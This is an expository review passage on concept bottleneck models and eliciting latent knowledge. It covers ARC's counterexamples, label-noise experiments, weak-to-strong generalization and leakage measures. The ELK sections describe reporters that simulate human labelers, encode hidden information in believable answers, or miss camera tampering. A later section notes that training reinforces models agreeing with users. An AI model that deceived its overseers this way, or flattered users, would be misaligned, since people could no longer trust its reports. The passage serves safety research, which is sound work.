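ARC's harder counterexample is a code that passes these checks. For example, radiologists might see nothing wrong on 840 scans but know from experience that about 40 of the patients have a tumour behind a rib. They don't know which 40, so they leave that concept blank on all 840. A translator outputs "yes" for the 40 patients with a hidden tumour, while another head outputs "yes" for 40 patients with weak hearts. If the final task is to predict who will survive an operation, and survival depends more on the heart, the second head is more useful to the label predictor. Each of its answers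 is believable and the total is what the radiologists expect, so checking the answers against each other doesn't reveal the code.

The code works because the radiologists' evidence doesn't determine the answers. In ARC's simplest illustration, a reporter is asked about the dark side of the moon and can claim anything without contradicting its other answers. Engineers can leave out obviously irrelevant questions. But when someone may have tampered with the camera, the video can't establish many relevant facts, including whether the tampering happened. The answer to that question could become part of the code.

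Concept labels restrict such codes. If every training scan had a label for the hidden tumour, the concept loss would penalise a head whose output indicated weak hearts instead. But this protection weakens as the weight λ on the concept loss decreases.

Rewarding answers that help a person would not solve the problem either. According to ARC, a simulator might help people predict future video more than a translator would, because the simulator has already taken the predicted video into account and its answers describe a world that works as people expect.

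### What a counterexample proves

A proposal that fails in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) worst case may still help in ordinary training. ARC acknowledged in its contest rules, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that the situations in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". It also accepts that its method may overlook strategies that work because of how real networks are structured.

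Some of the counterexamples also need stronger assumptions than others. A simple code needs only some spare room in the answers, which nearly every soft concept score has, so it is a realistic concern for concept layers. The harder code needs an efficient way to hide information in believable answers, which the Alignment Research Center describes as a substantial extra assumption. The argument against penalising computing time assumes that the labelers' reasoning is easy to imitate on every training question, but engineers may be able to prevent this by choosing harder questions.

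Christiano and colleagues would use several of the defeated proposals if they had to make a powerful system safer at short notice. They would train many reporters with different penalties and different sources of labels, and reject a plan if any reporter detected tampering. They reason that a reporter is probably not simulating people if it performs well in training and then raises an alarm that people would not have raised. A majority vote would lose this benefit, because most of the reporters might be simulating people. A hospital could likewise recheck a scan whenever any of several concept heads reports a tumour, though this would produce more false alarms. The method stops working if training rewards the alarms. Christiano and colleagues also expected it to fail for large networks that carry out their own search for good actions.

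### The theory in 2025 and 2026

ARC has since turned from designing penalties to explaining how networks produce their outputs. Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation in 2026, describes the plan in *Returning to ARC*. Researchers would explain mechanistically why a network performs well in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour on other inputs, and build that prediction into the loss. For a concept head, the explanation could show whether it matches its labels because it detects tumours or because it predicts radiologists' judgments. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because the loss would depend on more than behaviour.

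The results so far address a more basic problem, which is estimating a network's average output. Engineers usually do this by running the network on a sample of inputs, which can miss rare failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate the average from the network's weights instead, at least as accurately as sampling would for the same amount of computation. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (ARC, 2026) does this for simple, wide networks with random weights, and its estimates were more accurate than those from sampling. ARC describes these untrained networks as part of the "base case", and the result does not yet apply to a trained concept head.

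A doctor might not be able to read even a complete explanation. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), it could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand. An algorithm would use it instead. The method could therefore help to train or test named concept outputs, but it would not replace them.

Hidden structure remains an obstacle. One contest proposal was to detect simulators by how easily engineers could adapt them to predict people, but it failed because a simulator's workings might be scrambled. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) raises the same problem for whole networks. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Analysing a finished network would be hopeless if its weights were scrambled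 this way, so ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training. ARC's work on detecting when a network gets a good result for the wrong reason, its closest work to the problem of concept heads, is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding explanations is not much harder than training the network. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) offers a reason for optimism based on how training already works. Training manages both to memorise some facts and to compress others into a general theory, though a sceptic could have doubted this before anyone had trained a large network. A search for explanations might strike a similar balance. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious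 goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

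## How far do trained models copy their labelers' mistakes?

In theory, a concept head averages out random labeling mistakes and learns the ones it can predict. Researchers can easily test the first claim by flipping some trusted labels at random. They can test the second with labels written by other models, because a model's mistakes usually follow a pattern.

### Flipping labels at random

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, used the bird photographs and a second collection, Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. They flipped each yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability of up to 40%, then trained concept bottleneck models on the result. Most of these models used independent training and a linear label predictor, which adds up the concept scores with a weight on each. The results for the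 birds were:

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Concept accuracy fell slowly, while species accuracy fell sharply. Each bird has 112 concepts, so the drop in concept accuracy from 96.5% to 85.4% means about 16 wrong concept scores per bird instead of 4. Flipping only the concept labels reduced accuracy almost as much as flipping both the concept and species labels.

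The last column shows the errors that remain after someone corrects every concept. The concept head no longer affects the answer at that point, so these errors come from the label predictor, which learned from the flipped labels. At 40%, it gave almost no weight to "grey back" when identifying Le Conte's sparrow, although this had been one of the bird's most informative features. An expert who corrected all 112 scores would still get the wrong species almost half the time.

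About 23% of concepts lost more accuracy than average when labels were flipped, and Park and colleagues call these "susceptible". With 40% of labels flipped, scores for susceptible concepts were right 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the others. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the label predictor were also the most susceptible. Park and colleagues suggest that rare but informative concepts suffer most because random flips outnumber the few images that show them.

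An accuracy below 50% is surprising because, with unlimited data, the best score would stay on the correct side of 0.5 even at this rate of random flips. But the bird set has only about 30 training photographs per species, and Park and colleagues trained the whole image network, which may be large enough to memorise individual photographs' flipped labels.

With 40% of labels flipped, joint training gave a species accuracy of 50.1%, far better than independent training, but concept accuracy fell to 57.3%. On the other animal dataset, the jointly trained model still identified the animal correctly 81.7% of the time, with a concept accuracy of 57.4%. Concept accuracy was little better than chance on both datasets, and anyone who checked only the final answers would have missed this.

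Park and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. The first part, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, which makes the network less likely to fit individual wrong labels. With 40% of labels flipped, it raised accuracy on susceptible concepts only from 39.6% to 43.7%. In the second part, a person corrects the most uncertain scores first, meaning those closest to 0.5. With 20% of labels flipped, species accuracy was 54.2% with the first part alone. Correcting the ten most uncertain scores raised it to 85.1%, while correcting ten at random raised it only to 65.6%. The larger gain therefore came from human correction after training. With 40% flipped, species accuracy reached only 12.4% even with both parts together.

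### A loss that trusts labels less

In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the concept loss itself by adapting preference optimization, a way of training language models on comparisons between answers. At each step, the network draws a yes-or-no answer at random according to its own score, and training pushes the score towards the label only if the answer differs from it. The method therefore assumes that the label is better than the network's answer, but not that it is correct. In their experiments, they flipped labels with probability 0.1 to 0.4 on the same two animal collections and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

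With the usual cross-entropy loss, a "yes" label pushes a score q up with strength 1 − q, and a "no" label pushes it down with strength q. According to Penaloza and colleagues' formula, their loss squares both strengths on average. If a fraction p of the labels for some kind of image say "yes", the usual pushes balance at q = p. The squared pushes balance when

p(1 − q)² = (1 − p)q², which gives q = √p / (√p + √(1 − p))

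If 90% of labels are "yes", the score settles at 0.75 under the new loss instead of 0.9. The network becomes less confident, which should make it less likely to fit stray labels. But the score is still above 0.5 exactly when most labels are "yes", so the new loss cannot lead a head to reject a mistake that most labelers share. Penaloza and colleagues also prove that wrong labels distort the training signal less under their loss than under cross-entropy. This is partly because their loss shrinks the signal from every label, including correct ones.

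Across the random flips, models trained with the new loss generally kept more of their accuracy, on both concepts and final answers, than models trained with cross-entropy. Penaloza and colleagues also tried two more realistic kinds of mistake on the birds. In one, they flipped 10% of the labels that crowdworkers had felt surest about, and up to 40% of those they had felt least sure about. Cross-entropy then gave a concept AUC of 0.876 and the new loss 0.913. Concept AUC is the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher score than an image without it, so 0.5 is chance.

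In the other, they altered labels within groups of related concepts, for example recording a red wing as brown. Altering labels with a probability of 0.4 lowered the concept AUC from 0.937 to 0.652 with cross-entropy and from 0.952 to 0.695 with the new loss. With the new loss, species accuracy held up much better than the concept AUC, falling only from 80.0% to 78.0%.

These mistakes have some structure, but they don't test whether a head copies its labelers. A blurred photograph may make a flipped label more likely, but the correct label is still more likely than the wrong one. Park and colleagues' structured tests flip the labels of neighbouring concepts together. They have the same limitation, because nothing in the photograph shows which labels are wrong. A radiologist who overlooks every tumour behind a rib makes a different kind of mistake, because the scan shows when the label will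 be wrong.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) compared random label mistakes with those made by vision models. They used Elements, a collection of computer-generated pictures in which every shape, colour and texture is known exactly. They trained small concept heads on the internal values of a frozen, pretrained image network. One head learned from true labels with 25% flipped at random. Others learned from labels produced by three vision models: CLIP and DINOv3, which measure how well a picture matches a phrase, and Grounding DINO, which looks for objects that fit a description.

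| Source of labels | Head agrees with its labels | Head agrees with the truth | Final accuracy, trained label predictor | Final accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth with 25% flipped | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The first head's outputs differed from a quarter of its labels, and in those cases the outputs were nearly always correct. The outputs of the heads trained on CLIP's and DINOv3's labels matched those labels much more often than they matched the truth. Missing information does not explain these errors, because the first head reached 98% using the same frozen network's internal values.

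For the last column, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the trained label predictor with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. Accuracy with Grounding DINO's labels fell to 4%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Grounding DINO rarely detected the shapes, probably because it was trained on natural photographs. Since most concepts are absent from any one picture, a head that keeps predicting "absent" can have a concept accuracy of 85% and still be useless. This failure was not visible with the trained label predictors because they had learned to decode whatever information the scores contained.

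Schmalwasser and colleagues explain the difference with a formula for simple heads. Let f(x) be the frozen network's internal values for a picture x, c̃(x) the label given and c\*(x) the true label. The wrong labels pull the head away from the truth in proportion to the average of

(c̃(x) − c\*(x)) × f(x)

Suppose a labeling model labels a picture "boat" whenever it detects the texture of water. The label error is +1 on many pictures where the internal value for water is high, so the average is large and the head learns to treat water as evidence of a boat. Random flips aren't linked to a misleading feature, so they pull both "yes" and "no" scores towards the middle and leave the pictures in roughly the same order. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose comparing labeling models by the correlation between label errors and internal values. Grounding DINO did slightly best of the three on that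 measure, but its head did worst under the correct rule, so a low correlation is not enough to make labels safe.

Random mistakes also stop averaging out once they outnumber correct labels. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) trains one model on data held by several organisations. In its experiments, corrupting 30% of concept labels reduced concept accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points, but corrupting 60% did substantial damage. If 60% of yes-or-no labels are flipped, most labels are wrong, so a head that averages them perfectly will learn the wrong answer.

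Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a more general account of which mistakes a trained model, the "student", picks up from its labeler. They study students that fit labels by squared error and can express only some patterns in the data. For the simplest such student,

student's error = A + the part of the labeler's error that the student can express

where A is the part of the truth that the student cannot express. The labeler's own error consists of a part the student can express and a part it cannot. Training filters out the second part, so the student beats its labeler when that part is larger than A. Two sets of labelers can therefore be equally inaccurate and still produce different students. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the labelers' average squared error is 5 in both cases, while the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

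This helps explain why Schmalwasser and colleagues' head ignored random flips better than Park and colleagues' networks did. A small head on frozen values cannot express thousands of unrelated flips, whereas a large trainable network can come closer. The simple synthetic pictures probably helped too. According to the formula, a student that can express more patterns has a smaller A, but it can also copy more of the labeler's mistakes.

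Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data isn't enough to determine whether copying has occurred. They construct two possible worlds with the same inputs, labelers and trained students, but a student is more accurate than its labeler in one world and less accurate in the other. Distinguishing the worlds requires some true labels, so a hospital can't find out whether its concept head is more accurate than its radiologists just by running the head on more scans.

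The species-wide bird labels also contain systematic mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues checked which patch of the photograph most influenced each concept score in their patch-based network. When trained on these labels, the network often relied on the bird's head to score body, wing and tail concepts, presumably because the head helps to identify the species. They also tested a concept embedding model, a variant that stores a vector for each concept as well as a score, and found that its scores barely changed when they covered up the relevant body part.

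Careless crowdworkers cannot explain much of the mismatch between the species-wide labels and the marks for individual photographs, because where the crowdworkers were most certain, agreement rose by only about two percentage points, to 84%. Park and colleagues treated the species-wide labels as correct, so their 96.5% result on unflipped labels may include mistakes copied from those labels.

### Labels written by models

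In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) asked whether large pretrained models could replace human concept labelers. They used the bird dataset, CelebA and Shapes3D (computer-generated scenes). Every method received the same concept names, taken from the human labels, so any difference between methods came from the labeling and training, not the choice of concepts.

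Debole and colleagues first compared the models' labels with the human ones. Precision is the share of "yes" labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the labeler finds. On the bird pictures, Grounding DINO had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90%. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, had a precision of 92% but a recall of only 66%. On the face pictures, LLaVA was the best labeler, with a precision of 69% and a recall of 67%. On the synthetic scenes, no labeler did well on both measures. CLIP had a precision of 32% and a recall of 30%, even though the concepts were mostly plain colours and shapes. The researchers suspect that these scenes were too unlike the labelers' training data.

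They then trained concept bottleneck models on each set of labels. To measure leakage, they ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the final answer, using the true labels. They gave one simple classifier the true labels for the first few concepts and another the model's scores for the same concepts. If the scores predict the final answer better than the true labels do, the scores must carry information that the labels don't. They repeated this with more and more concepts and averaged the results. The average falls between 0 and 1, and a higher number means more leakage.

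| Source of labels | Scenes: concept AUC / leakage | Faces: concept AUC / leakage | Birds: concept AUC / leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.91 / 0.10 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.02 |
| LLaVA | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.43 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.25 / 0.01 |

Human labels gave the most accurate concepts on all three collections. Among the model-labeled heads, only the one that used Grounding DINO's bird labels had an AUC far above chance, and those were also the best model labels. Taken literally, an AUC of 0.17 would mean that examples without a concept usually score higher than examples with it, so the low figures are better evidence of how the heads rank than of their exact quality.

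Leakage did not follow the same order. On the faces, where the final task is to predict gender, every head trained on model-written labels leaked more than the head trained on human labels. On the birds, the head trained on human labels leaked most. Low leakage can also mean that the scores contain little useful information. With Grounding DINO's labels for the synthetic scenes, leakage was only 0.06, but the final answers were close to random. With CLIP's labels for the same scenes, the final answers were nearly as good as with human labels, even though the concept scores were poor.

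Language models can also write labels without seeing the pictures. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of the 112 concepts each bird species has. Its answers scored 21.8% for similarity to the human labels. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers identified the species correctly 68.5% of the time, compared with 74.3% for a model trained on the human labels. The similarity score probably measures something narrower than the rate of agreement, such as overlap among the concepts marked "present", because if only 21.8% of the answers agreed, reversing every answer would raise agreement to 78.2%.

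The labelers in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Debole and colleagues did not test larger ones because of their cost. Better labelers should make fewer mistakes, but any that remain will come from one model's biases and be repeated across the whole training set, whereas human labelers may disagree with each other.

### Language models with flawed supervision

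Work on language models has produced more hopeful results. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a strong pretrained model on a weaker model's answers to test whether it could outperform the weaker model, a result called weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level model supervised by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them, even though it was trained only to match the weaker model's answers.

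A weak model's mistakes are partly systematic, so this is evidence that a network can avoid learning some systematic mistakes in its labels. According to later theory, this can happen because the student is able to express more than its teacher, because training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or because engineers stop training before the student has absorbed all the teacher's errors. If stopping early is the reason, more training on the same labels can make the student less truthful.

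How much a student copies its teacher's mistakes also depends on what the student already represents. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Burns and colleagues found that strong student models recovered more of the truth if they first trained on unlabeled text related to the task, probably because this made the intended concept easier for the network to use than the teacher's misunderstanding of it. The students still avoided only some of their teachers' errors. A habit such as agreeing with the user is simple and earns a lot of reward, so training tends to reinforce it.

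In two other lines of work from 2023, researchers introduced the mistakes deliberately. The first built "quirky" models, which *MechELK* (2026) describes as learning to give wrong answers while keeping their knowledge of the right ones. Because the researchers know both answers, they can test whether the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal values, matches the right answer or the trained error. Finke and colleagues continued this line with models trained to withhold answers. The second, on measurement tampering, turned the SmartVault problem into a test of whether a method can tell real successes from cases where something has interfered with the measurements to make them look good.

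A probe is almost the same as a concept head on a frozen language model, and it can learn the wrong thing even from correct labels. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". People can check a map and label the statement false, but the language model may have no information either way. A probe trained to separate true from false statements in such cases may learn the labelers' choices instead of what the model represents.

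### Telling the model how its labels are flawed

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) pairs each training example with a description of the evaluator who judged it, including the evaluator's weaknesses. After training, users describe an ideal evaluator, in the hope that the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

In one experiment, a language model with 8 billion parameters was trained to write about politics from articles that all had a progressive or conservative slant. When asked for unbiased writing, the model trained with correct descriptions of the articles was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without descriptions. Descriptions attached to the wrong articles gave no benefit (49.4%). The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so correct descriptions undid a little less than half of the drop. The grader was an AI model closely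 related to the one that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the scores.

The second experiment used a task with a definite right answer, judging whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. A model with 7 billion parameters earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and s points for accepting one, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5 and stood for how easily the evaluator could be fooled. A model that knows s earns more by rejecting wrong sums whenever s is below 1. Without knowing s, it earns about the same on average either way, so the reward gives it no reason to reject them.

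After training the model, the researchers gave it a description of an evaluator who could not be fooled at all, a kind that had not appeared in its training. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. The result varied greatly between runs. In six of nine runs the model learned to use the description, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users about as often as before.

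A hospital could try the same with a concept head by recording how it obtained each label, for example "one radiologist, X-ray only" or "biopsy", and then asking for the score a biopsy would give. This requires a training set with labels of different quality. If every label comes from radiologists who overlook the same tumours, the description never changes and the network can't learn what a better label would look like. The hospital must also know how each kind of label is flawed, and labelers are often unaware of their own blind spots.

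### When the truth came through

Concept heads recovered the truth almost completely in only one of these settings, where a quarter of the labels were wrong at random and the head was too small to fit the errors. Larger networks trained on flipped bird labels recovered it for most concepts, but failed on many of the concepts that mattered most to the final answer. When the mistakes followed a pattern, language models recovered part of the truth, while heads trained on CLIP's labels recovered almost none.

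The type of mistake therefore matters more than how many there are. Someone auditing concept labels would learn more from checking whether the errors cluster on a recognisable kind of input than from an overall error rate.

The successes with language models apply best to a concept head on a large pretrained network, where the intended concept may already be easy to read off, and less well to a small image network that learns its concepts mainly from the labels. Weak-to-strong experiments also train the whole student, whereas a head on a frozen network can only combine the values that network computes.

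The evidence for copying is also indirect because the heads trained on CLIP's labels copied another vision model, not people. CLIP mislabeled simple shapes that almost any person would have labeled correctly. None of these experiments trained a concept head on mostly correct labels with a small, realistic human blind spot, then checked whether the network's internal values still contained the correct answer when the head's output was wrong.

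## How does training on the final task put extra information into a concept score?

A concept head trained on perfect labels can still produce misleading scores. Concept accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls, so the score can vary on the correct side without losing accuracy. Joint training can make this variation carry information that helps predict the final answer.

### A "striped" score that also encodes the background

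Suppose a network is given photographs of animals, half of them striped. Its only concept is "striped", and its final task is to predict whether each photograph was taken outdoors. Half of them were, and stripes are equally common indoors and outdoors, so knowing whether an animal has stripes doesn't help with the prediction.

Early in joint training, the label predictor can only guess. However, the concept head's internal values also reflect the background, so the "striped" score happens to be slightly higher outdoors. The label predictor can reduce the task loss a little by relying on this difference. The task loss then sends a correction back through the label predictor to the concept head, which widens the difference. A wider difference is more useful to the label predictor, so the process continues until the concept loss stops it. The scores might end up like this:

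| | Outdoors | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Not striped | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the score is right about stripes in every photograph. A small network can also learn to answer "outdoors" when the score is 0.4 or 0.9 and "indoors" when it is 0.1 or 0.6, and these answers are always right. If a user then replaces each score with the true value for stripes, 0 or 1, the information about the background is lost and the accuracy of the final answer drops from 100% to 50%.

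Using natural logarithms, these shifts raise the average concept loss from about 0 to only 0.31, while lowering the task loss from 0.69, the loss for guessing, to about 0. They therefore lower the total loss whenever the weight λ on the concept loss is below about 2.3. Raising λ further may only make the shifts smaller. If the scores were 0.99 and 0.95 with stripes, and 0.05 and 0.01 without, the concept loss would be only 0.03, and the shifts would lower the total loss up to a λ of about 23. At a high enough λ, the shifts become too small for the label predictor to use. This takes a higher λ if the model passes on logits, because 0.99 and 0.95 then become 4.6 and 2.9, which are further apart.

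In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace the problem to the concept loss. This loss requires each concept to be recoverable from its part of the network, but it doesn't penalize that part for containing other information. If a model represents each concept by a long list of numbers instead of one score, that list could encode the whole image without increasing the concept loss.

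### Measuring the extra information

Researchers measure leakage with mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about an answer y is its entropy,

H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer with even odds. If H(y | s) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone learns s, the mutual information is

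I(s; y) = H(y) − H(y | s)

In the example, knowing the true concept c doesn't reduce the one bit of uncertainty about the background, so I(c; y) = 0. Knowing the score ĉ removes all of it, so I(ĉ; y) = 1 bit.

Parisini and colleagues define two forms of leakage. Concepts-task leakage occurs when a score contains more information about the final answer than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage occurs when two scores contain more information about each other than the true concepts do. They turn these definitions into scores between 0 and 1:

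CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

They then average CTL over concepts and ICL over pairs of concepts. The "striped" score has a CTL of 1, the maximum.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a conditional form instead:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

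Here c stands for all the concepts and ĉ for all the scores. The formula measures how much information about the answer someone would gain from the scores after seeing every true concept. In the "striped" example, this amount is also 1 bit.

The two approaches can disagree. Suppose two independent concepts are each present half the time, and the answer is "yes" if either is present. If the score for concept 1 also reveals concept 2, that score alone determines the answer, and its CTL is 0.62. The conditional form gives zero, because the true values of the two concepts already determine the answer.

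CTL can also be zero when the conditional form is not. Suppose the animal network must report both stripes and background, but its "striped" score depends only on the background. The score then gives 1 bit of information about the answer, as the true concept does, so its CTL is zero, while the conditional form gives 1 bit. Concept accuracy would also reveal this failure, since the score would be right about stripes only half the time.

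Almudévar and colleagues use a broader definition, I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ), which counts any information about the input x beyond the concept, whether or not it helps with the answer.

All these quantities are hard to estimate from data. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate the conditional form by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing their losses. They tested this on artificial scores whose extra information they could control. The estimates generally followed the true amount, but they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for mutual information.

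### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage by training versions of the knee X-ray model with only one concept each. A predictor given that concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80 in the arthritis grade, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with a single concept score had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. The single score therefore contained much more information about the grade than the concept it was named after, even at λ = 1, the value Koh and colleagues had chosen.

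Leakage can occur even when the task loss never reaches the concept head, although the results for sequential training had suggested that it might stop. The single-concept errors there were 0.56 to 0.76, much closer to those for the true values. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* demonstrated the leakage soon afterwards. The researchers trained a concept head to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using only pictures of other digits, so every label was "no". They then froze the head and trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using its two scores. The concept labels contained no information, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

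The scores were useful because a soft score depends on how far a picture is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and that distance reflects other features of the picture. The "4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main way the pictures differed, and that feature alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. This information was a by-product of concept training, not of training on the final task, and the label predictor used it.

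Joint training can also add information to the concept scores that helps with the final task. In another experiment from the same paper, the answer was whether at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had labels for only two. The true values of those two concepts alone allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the unlabeled third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

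The paper's suggestion that hard scores can leak too is based on a different kind of result. The researchers randomly divided pictures of digits into "yes" and "no" groups 100 times, and used the groups as meaningless concepts. Hard scores for these concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, and soft scores with 92%. By the definitions above, hard scores that match their labels leak nothing, because the random labels carry that information, so only the improvement from soft scores would count as leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) supports this reading. On data whose concepts are uninformative by design, a model with soft scores was highly accurate, while one with hard scores was only about 50% accurate.

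Hard scores can still carry extra information through their mistakes. If a head misses stripes mainly in indoor photographs, a wrong "no" makes an indoor background more likely. With independent training, the label predictor is trained only on true concept labels, so it can't learn what such mistakes indicate.

### What increases leakage

Parisini and colleagues tested different values of λ on a small synthetic task with two concepts, where the answer is "yes" if either is present. With hard scores and independent training, concept 1's scores before rounding were mostly near 0 or 1. With joint training at λ = 1, the scores split into groups according to concept 2 and the final answer, although concept accuracy was essentially unchanged. At λ = 0.01, the distribution of scores resembled the final answer's distribution more than concept 1's. Correcting the concepts one at a time steadily improved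 the hard model's answers but helped less in models with more leakage.

To test their leakage scores, Parisini and colleagues measured how much leakage harms interventions. They replaced all of a model's concept scores with the true values and compared its accuracy with that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. The shortfall in accuracy can differ greatly between models that look equally good, as it did for the two image models with perfect concept accuracy. In one pair trained at λ = 5, the model that passed on probabilities had no shortfall, while the one that passed on logits fell short by 30 percentage points.

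They then trained many models on eight datasets, varying λ and the type of score, and checked whether the leakage scores predicted the shortfall. These are some of the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. The older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, tests how well each concept score predicts the other concepts.

| Data | CTL | ICL | Older measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple coloured shapes | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
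| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL's correlations were statistically significant on all eight, ranging from 0.49 to 0.84, and it predicted better than ICL on seven. The skin-lesion result is the most relevant to medicine but also the weakest. Its correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models. Some of the correlation may come from λ, which affects both leakage and interventions.

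Using these scores, Parisini and colleagues identified four causes of leakage.

The most direct cause of leakage is weak concept supervision, meaning a low λ. But when λ was above about 10, some models failed to learn the final task, and in one case leakage rose again to well above its minimum.

Leakage also increases when a score can carry more information than its concept requires. A yes-or-no concept needs only two values, so probabilities can carry extra information and logits can carry even more. Models with logits had a higher lowest achievable leakage than models with probabilities, and raising λ was less effective at reducing their leakage.

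Missing concepts have a similar effect. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets, including 90 of the 112 bird concepts and 8 of the 18 skin-lesion concepts. The best accuracy possible using the true values of the remaining concepts fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. Leakage rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and λ. At low λ, the models' final accuracy hardly changed, because leakage made up for the missing concepts.

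This is the danger in the biopsy example, where the model has no concept for whether a cancer has spread. Its "high grade" score might be 0.4 for a low-grade tumour that has spread and 0.1 for one that hasn't. A doctor who sees 0.4 may take it for uncertainty and correct it to 0. The doctor is right about the grade, but the correction removes the model's only information about the spread, so the model may recommend too little treatment.

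Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign when concepts are missing. However, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting a concept can make answers worse even when leakage comes arbitrarily close to meeting the proposed conditions for being benign.

The last cause is a label predictor that is too simple for the task. Many models use a linear one because people can easily see how much weight it gives each concept. But suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the true values can separate "yes" from "no", so training can solve the task only by distorting the scores, for example like this:

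| Concepts present | Score 1 | Score 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only concept 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Only concept 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the rule "answer yes if the sum is above 1.25" is always right. The label predictor is easy to understand only because part of the computation it would otherwise do is already built into the scores. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, using a linear label predictor on a nonlinear task increased leakage in 7 of 9 combinations, and a high λ generally did not offset the increase.

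### Finding leakage in a particular decision

An average leakage score doesn't show which answers depend on the extra information. Ragkousis and Parbhoo find those answers by using a decision tree as the label predictor. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort each case into a final group, which determines the answer.

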